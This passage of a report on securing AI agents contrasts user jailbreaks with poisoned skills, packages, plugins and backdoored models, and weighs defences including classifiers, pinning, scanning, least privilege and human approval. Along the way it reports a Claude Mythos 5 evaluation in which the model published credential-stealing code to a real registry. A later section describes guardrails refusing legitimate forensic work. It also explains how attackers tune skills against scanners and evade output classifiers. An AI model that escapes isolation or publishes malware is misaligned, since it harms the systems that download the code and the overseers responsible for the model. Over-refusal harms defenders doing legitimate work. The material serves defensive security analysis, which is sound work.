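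How common attacks appear also depends on how they are defined. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills, seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload. Liu and colleagues confirmed malice in fewer than 4% of the skills their automated analysis had flagged. Counting every flagged skill as an attack would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

However, the count by Liu and colleagues may be too low. They didn't run the 94,093 skills that looked harmless in the automated analysis, and they stopped each test after 60 seconds. They could easily have missed a skill that waited for an outside page to change. Their dataset and the one from Koc and colleagues are public, so other researchers can check both.

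### Old malware in a new shop

Many of the early ClawHub attacks were largely ordinary package malware distributed through a new kind of marketplace. According to OpenSourceMalware, attackers used skills to persuade users to run malicious commands themselves, so the agent didn't need to make a mistake. Koc and colleagues also point to an earlier study of over 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found weak vetting and changes after approval.

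In Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*, Tony Anscombe of ESET compares public skills to open-source code without community oversight. Developers relied on open registries before there were defences for them, and in this view agents are at a similar stage.

The Paperclip attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, with variants of the same credential-stealing program. Outside researchers reported one package in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills lasted 22 days.

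This wasn't a controlled experiment. The packages contained malicious code from the start, while the skills started as clean copies of a real project and kept the harmful command in a secondary document. PyPI also has an established community that looks for malware. If the difference is mostly due to that community's experience, it should shrink as people learn to watch skill marketplaces. But malicious text, and changes made to a skill that started clean, would still be harder to catch than a suspicious file in a new package.

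### Installs and victims

By August 2, the cloned Paperclip skills showed over 1.7 million installs in total. Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of people, because installing several related skills adds to several counters. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so the total could reflect about that many installations, each counted roughly six times. Some installs also happened before July 11, while the skills were still clean.

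An installation did harm only if the agent later followed the malicious guide or ran the altered software. Zenity Labs ran the skills in its own test environment and saw the program collect credentials, but it doesn't know how many people lost any. The company announced its wider findings on malicious skills together with a new scanning service (Zenity, 2026), so it had a commercial reason to present the threat as serious, but it was open about the limits of the install counts.

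AIR's figure of 26,000 is more informative about harm than the larger install count, because AIR could count an agent only after it ran the script. But the install count is easier to verify. The counters were public, and archived pages still show the skills on the trending list, whereas only AIR could see the messages its script sent.

### What marketplace scanning catches

OpenClaw now has VirusTotal scan every skill published on ClawHub. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*, the marketplace can automatically approve skills that look harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans active skills daily. The share of malicious skills on ClawHub was much lower in May than in February, which is consistent with scanning having helped, although Koi and ClawHub used different methods to identify malicious skills.

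Daily scans are a good response to an attacker who changes a skill's own files, as the Paperclip attacker did, but they may not help when only a linked page changes. OpenSourceMalware found ClawHub skills that used this weakness in a real campaign by sending people to a convincing fake OpenClaw website that supplied the malware.

Some attacks get through even when the harmful part is in the skill. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (April 2026) concluded that ClawHub's checks could stop crude attacks, but found a skill with a remote-control backdoor that had passed them. Qu and colleagues report that automated analysis caught 90.7% of their malicious skills, while 2.5% got past both that analysis and the model's own safeguards. At that rate, an attacker would need about 40 skills for one to succeed.

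Attackers can often test their skills in private before publishing them. The Hacker News reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector and several others in June 2026, and concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes. Jailbreaking can also involve repeated attempts, but an attacker who privately tests a skill against a downloaded scanner doesn't risk losing an account.

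Kan and colleagues found that a language-model reviewer rejected 98.3% of malicious tool updates when it could read the code, but only 6.7% when the code was disguised. Running the tools in isolation and monitoring their behaviour worked better. The monitor flagged all 30 malicious versions and none of the 30 harmless ones, but it missed another version that behaved well in isolation and attacked only during ordinary use.

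## Which defences work against which attack

A filter that stops 99% of jailbreak attempts won't stop a malicious package from running code at installation, because that code never passes through the filter. Even a perfect defence against one attack would not stop the other, so a deployer needs defences against each. A few controls help with both because they limit what the agent can do, no matter who is directing it.

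### Defences against jailbreaking

#### Safety training

Safety training changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model has it until someone edits that copy's weights. It can be very weak on its own. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attackers with little skill got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98–100% of the time in every field tested. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked without changes.

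Smarter models aren't much better at resisting attacks. In a competition that the UK's AISI ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Davies, who works at AISI, credits recent progress to developers' deliberate spending on safeguards, including extra training and separate classifiers.

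#### Input and output classifiers

A classifier is a second model that checks the conversation and can block it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the main model produced it. To cover a new threat, the developer can change the list and generate new examples.

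The first version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Its output classifier also checked answers without access to the prompt, so attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. These tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

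*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixed this weakness by checking each answer together with its question, then reduced the compute the system needs. In the final version, a probe reads internal activations the model has already computed, which adds almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

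Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
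| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large, but the evidence that the final version is harder to jailbreak is weaker than it looks. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version also refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it.

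Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe. The automated technique that AISI announced in February 2026 also produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

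A classifier also covers only the subjects its developer chose. The classifiers in the table would not stop a user who wanted ransomware. Anthropic's separate cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak that led to the June export controls in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

#### How much effort a jailbreak takes

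AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so it also measures how long its experts take to find them. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies reports a rise from about 10 minutes to over seven hours. The comparison slightly exaggerates the progress, because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew.

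The effort needed to jailbreak a single model varies just as much, depending on the type of harm. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers have concentrated on a few catastrophic risks, so a company can't assume that its coding agent has the stronger protection.

Some developers' models are also harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would each take under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. In November, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt had a 6.2% chance of extracting help with biological weapons from Gemini 4 Neon, close to its figure for chemical weapons.

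Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but this does not rule out less severe ones.

#### Account monitoring and identity checks

Account monitoring looks for patterns across a user's requests, such as a long run of refusals on one subject. It works best against attackers who need many tries and can't easily get another account.

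Identity checks help defend against the false claims of permission that Cisco Talos found in attackers' logs. Organisations that want Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These checks can't guarantee that every employee is honest, and they make a verified organisation's login more valuable to a thief.

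### Defences against tampering

#### Pinning, signing and provenance

A deployer pins a component by recording a cryptographic hash of the version it has reviewed. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different hash. The installer computes the hash again and stops if it doesn't match. Pinning catches later changes to the component, but not a component that was already bad when the deployer reviewed it. It also doesn't cover outside pages the component relies on, and AIR's demonstration skill turned harmful through such a page while the skill itself stayed the same.

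A signature exposes impostors, but not a dishonest publisher or a thief who has stolen the publisher's private key.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a file. It can reveal that a package came from a stranger's laptop instead of the publisher's usual system. It would not have stopped the Amazon Q attack, because Amazon's own process released the code, so an accurate record would have looked normal.

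#### The Plugin4Shell flaw

Pinning a plugin to a commit, which is one exact snapshot of its code, works only if the software checks that it received that snapshot. On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four popular coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested the commit that marketplaces had pinned for each plugin but never verified what they received.

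Git, the version control system that stores the code, can confuse a snapshot's hash with a name that the repository's owner chose. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code and report that it had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) adds that Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default. This meant an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already installed on a user's machine, and the user wouldn't have to do anything.

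*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the repair takes one line of code. After fetching the plugin, the agent checks that it has the right snapshot and stops if it doesn't. Anthropic added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

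A marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent itself has to make the check. AIR notes that a marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that forbid the confusing names, which in practice means GitHub. This would exclude other hosts the agents support and wouldn't help users of Gemini CLI. Because GitHub forbids these names, plugins hosted there were probably safe from the main version of the attack, so AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents" is better read as an upper limit.

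The attacker also needs control of a plugin's repository, which is difficult but not rare. AIR's earlier research reports that 925 skills, affecting 134,000 agents, were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories. AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected by Plugin4Shell, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its central finding.

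#### Scanning

Scanners catch most malicious skills in some tests, but they often miss disguised code and harmful instructions written as prose. The agent's own refusals are an unreliable second line of defence. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files in an August 2026 study, *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code. Qu and colleagues measured far lower rates on other combinations of agents and skills, so no single rate applies to all agents.

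False alarms are a problem because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90.7% of malicious skills, the share caught in tests by Qu and colleagues, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 0.16% of the skills in a marketplace of 100,000 are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues found, the scanner would catch 145 of the 160 malicious skills and flag about 2,000 harmless ones. Only about 7% of its warnings would be correct, so someone would have to review every flagged skill or honest authors would lose their listings.

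Even a fast scanner leaves some early victims. Trent describes a cybersecurity evaluation that was accidentally connected to the real internet, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a package with credential-stealing code on PyPI. The registry removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a security company's scanner, from which the code stole credentials.

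A rule against installing any release less than a day old would have protected all 15 systems. It would have done little against the cloned Paperclip skills, whose malicious version stayed up for 22 days.

#### Reviewed catalogues

A company can restrict its agent to a catalogue of reviewed components. If every installation goes through an internal server that enforces the list, the agent can't install a package whose name it has invented, or one that a stranger's web page recommends. The catalogue still needs to pin each component to the version that was reviewed, because an approved component can change.

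Catalogues would be more practical if the work of reviewing were shared. In August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor editor, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and server configurations. This should make it easier to use one review for several agents, but also easier to attack several agents with one malicious plugin.

A company that uses a hosted model can't check the model file's hash or scan the weights for backdoors, so it has to trust the developer.

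### Defences that help against both

#### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires, and only while it needs it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners abroad, gives two invented examples that show why this helps against both kinds of attack.

In one example, an insider asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't one of the privileged IT staff, but the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In the other example, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Both attacks rely on permissions that the agent didn't need, although the first comes from a user and the second from someone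 who has tampered with a component.

Trent describes a real intrusion, reported by the security company Mandiant in September 2026, that excessive access probably made worse. An attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. The package stole GitHub tokens once installed, and the attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 internal repositories. Limiting each token to one repository would have made it harder for the worm to spread.

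#### Isolation and limits on outgoing traffic

Isolation means running the agent in a container or on a separate machine, away from the programmer's other files, so that a malicious package can damage only what is inside. It can't protect the project's own code, because the agent needs access to that code to work on it. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the evaluation where Mythos 5 was able to publish its package.

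Limits on outgoing traffic let the agent contact only approved addresses. They would block most programs that send stolen credentials to an attacker's server. But in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the private data left through a pull request on GitHub, a site that coding agents normally need to reach. Traffic limits also don't stop an agent from showing harmful text to a jailbreaking user.

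#### Human approval

Human approval can stop an action that every other control has missed, if the person understands the action and isn't the attacker. A jailbreaking user will approve the agent's next step, so the company needs a second person to approve consequential actions. Approval helps against a poisoned package only before installation, because the package's code then runs without needing approval.

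### Twelve controls against four attacks

The table assumes that each control works as its designers intended. "Limits damage" means that the attack may succeed but achieves less.

| Control | User's jailbreak | Poisoned package | Poisoned skill | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Stops some | No effect | Stops some instructions | Backdoor may survive it |
| Input and output classifiers | Strong on chosen subjects | No effect | Stop some instructions | Catch recognisable harm |
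| Account monitoring | Strong against repeated tries | No effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Identity checks | Limit who can try | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Pinning | No effect | Stops later changes | Stops changes to its own files | Stops swapped weights |
| Signing and provenance | No effect | Expose impostors | Expose impostors | Expose altered copies |
| Scanning | No effect | Good on known malware | Often misses prose | Promising but early |
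| Reviewed catalogue | Blocks some jailbreaking skills | Strong | Strong, except for linked pages | Depends on the developer |
| Least privilege | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Isolation | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Limit attacks on outsiders | Limit theft | Limit theft | Limit theft |
| Human approval | Needs a second person | Only before installation | Stops visible actions | Stops visible actions |

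#### Least privilege in the coding agent

Suppose the company moves the credential from the programmer's machine to a small separate service. The agent can ask this service to push code, but the service pushes only to review branches in one repository, and a colleague must approve the code before it reaches the main branch.

- A programmer who persuades the agent to push to the main branch fails, because the service refuses the request. The programmer can still get malware from the agent if the model is willing to write it.
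- A poisoned package searches the machine during installation and finds no credential. It can still copy the source code, or ask the service to push bad code for review.
- A poisoned skill can tell the agent to send the credential to an attacker, but the agent doesn't have it. The skill can still tell the agent to add a flaw to the code.
- A backdoored model can't leak the credential either, but it can write exploitable code when its trigger appears.

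Keeping the credential out of the model's prompt isn't enough, because a package could still find it in a file on the machine.

A control that protects against both attacks can reduce the total risk more than a stronger control against only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each year the company has a 10% chance of losing the credential through a jailbreak and, independently, a 5% chance of losing it through a package. The chance of losing it at least once is 14.5%. A filter that removes 99% of the jailbreak risk lowers this to about 5.1%. Moving the credential lowers it to about 3.0%, even if this removes only 80% of each risk. Using both lowers it to about 1.0%, nearly all of it from packages.

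The filter would look more useful if the company were mainly worried about what users could learn from the model, because limiting the agent's privileges doesn't stop it from explaining how to make a weapon.

### What the defences cost

#### Guardrails that block defenders

Talos uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate security work. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a breach of its systems when its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response. Evidence from an attack often contains malicious code and commands, so a guardrail may misclassify the investigator as the attacker.

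Talos argues that attackers have an advantage because they can use unrestricted models. That is partly true, but its analysis of attackers' logs found that many still used restricted models and got past refusals by falsely claiming to have permission. An investigator who truthfully claims permission could still be refused.

Average refusal rates can hide this problem. A classifier might refuse only 0.05% of all traffic, but those refusals may fall mostly on the few people who work in security or biology. Anthropic acknowledges in its September system card that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses. Fable 5.1 triggers fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5. It also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to the work at the centre of the June dispute.

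Tests increasingly measure both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores both. If it scored only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Talos recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and consider sending refused requests to an unrestricted model on their own machines. This would have helped Hugging Face, but an unrestricted model brings its own risk, so the company itself would have had to check the downloaded model and keep other employees from using it. A team could instead apply to a verification programme, but it would need to apply before an incident.

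#### Approval and delay

Approval prompts tire people, and many users choose "Always Allow" instead. If an agent makes 200 tool calls on a long job and a programmer spends 10 seconds checking each, the checks take over half an hour. If the company requires approval for only the five most consequential calls, the programmer can spend a full minute on each and still save 28 minutes. However, an attacker may be able to do harm through the other 195.

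Another way to address this problem is to have a classifier review most actions, as Claude Code does. The classifier isn't subject to fatigue, but it can make the same mistake every time, and an attacker can look for that mistake in advance.

Pinning has a different drawback, because a company that stays on a reviewed version also keeps that version's accidental bugs. With Plugin4Shell, users had to update the agent quickly to get the fix, even though automatic plugin updates had exposed them to the attack. A sensible policy is therefore to install urgent security fixes after only a short review and let other updates wait.

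### What the Five Eyes guidance asks of deployers

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) released joint guidance on agents on May 1, 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US civilian agency among them. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to start small and extend an agent's access and independence gradually, as testing justifies it.

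Its more specific recommendations cover most of the controls above:

- Give each agent its own identity and the minimum privileges for its task, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. Check permissions at each request, because an attacker can exploit one that the system checked only at start-up.
- Keep a registry of trusted third-party components, and allow only approved tools in approved versions.
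- Separate high-risk agents from other systems, and prevent agents from changing their own logs.
- Require human approval for actions that are costly to get wrong, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and deleting important records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, not the agent.
- Monitor tool calls and changes in privileges as well as the agent's final answers, and practise responding to a compromised agent.

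The guidance concentrates on containing an agent that goes wrong for any reason, so much of it applies to both attacks. It advises organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. ASD's ACSC also warns that monitoring an agent produces very large logs with much repetition, which makes important events harder to find.

The advice is stricter than common practice. A coding agent that can push to a company's main product can hardly be called low-risk or non-sensitive, so following the guidance literally would mean restricting the agent or no longer using it there. The guidance also gives dozens of recommendations but no measurements of how well each one works. A small company that can't adopt them all should probably begin with privileges, since removing a credential the agent doesn't need takes little effort and helps against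 all four attacks in the table.
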